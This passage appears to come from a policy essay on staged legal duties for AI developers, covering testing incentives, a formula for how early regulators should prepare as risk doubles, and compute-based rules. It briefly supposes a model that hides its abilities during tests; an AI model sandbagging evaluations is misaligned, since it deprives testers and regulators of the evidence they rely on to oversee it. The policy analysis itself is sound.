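Under this scheme, a developer that can't or won't provide the evidence should have to meet the duty at the next stage. If developers could stay at the lowest stage by running no tests, they would have a good reason not to run any.

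### When change is too fast to observe

A staged burden works only if the government can move from one stage to the next before the danger arrives. If the risk keeps doubling, the government should start preparing for the next stage when the risk reaches:

threshold / 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose it takes eight months to test a model, agree on the results and set up an approval process. If the risk doubles every year, the government should begin when the risk is 1.9%, so that the process is ready when the risk reaches 3%. If the risk doubles every two months, it grows 16-fold during the delay. The government would then have to begin at about 0.2%, when the risk barely justifies making developers publish their test results. Slow detection, as with Anthropic's January break-in, makes this worse.

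If Yudkowsky is right that AI could leap from seemingly harmless to overwhelmingly powerful, there may be no intermediate evidence. A model that hides its abilities during tests would also leave testers with little or no evidence. The government could respond by limiting how much larger or more capable each new model may be than the last one that passed its tests. This would give testers more chances to notice a problem, but it would not help much if a small increase in size produced a large increase in ability.

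The government could also base duties on what it can observe before training starts, such as the amount of computing power, though this is a crude measure of danger. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power for process rules, because covering a harmless model by mistake mainly creates extra paperwork. A ban could block a valuable model by the same mistake, so the government would need better evidence that the computing limit corresponds to real danger. If the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself, the government would have to decide before training whether the arguments about what could cause one are strong enough to justify the risk of blocking a valuable model.
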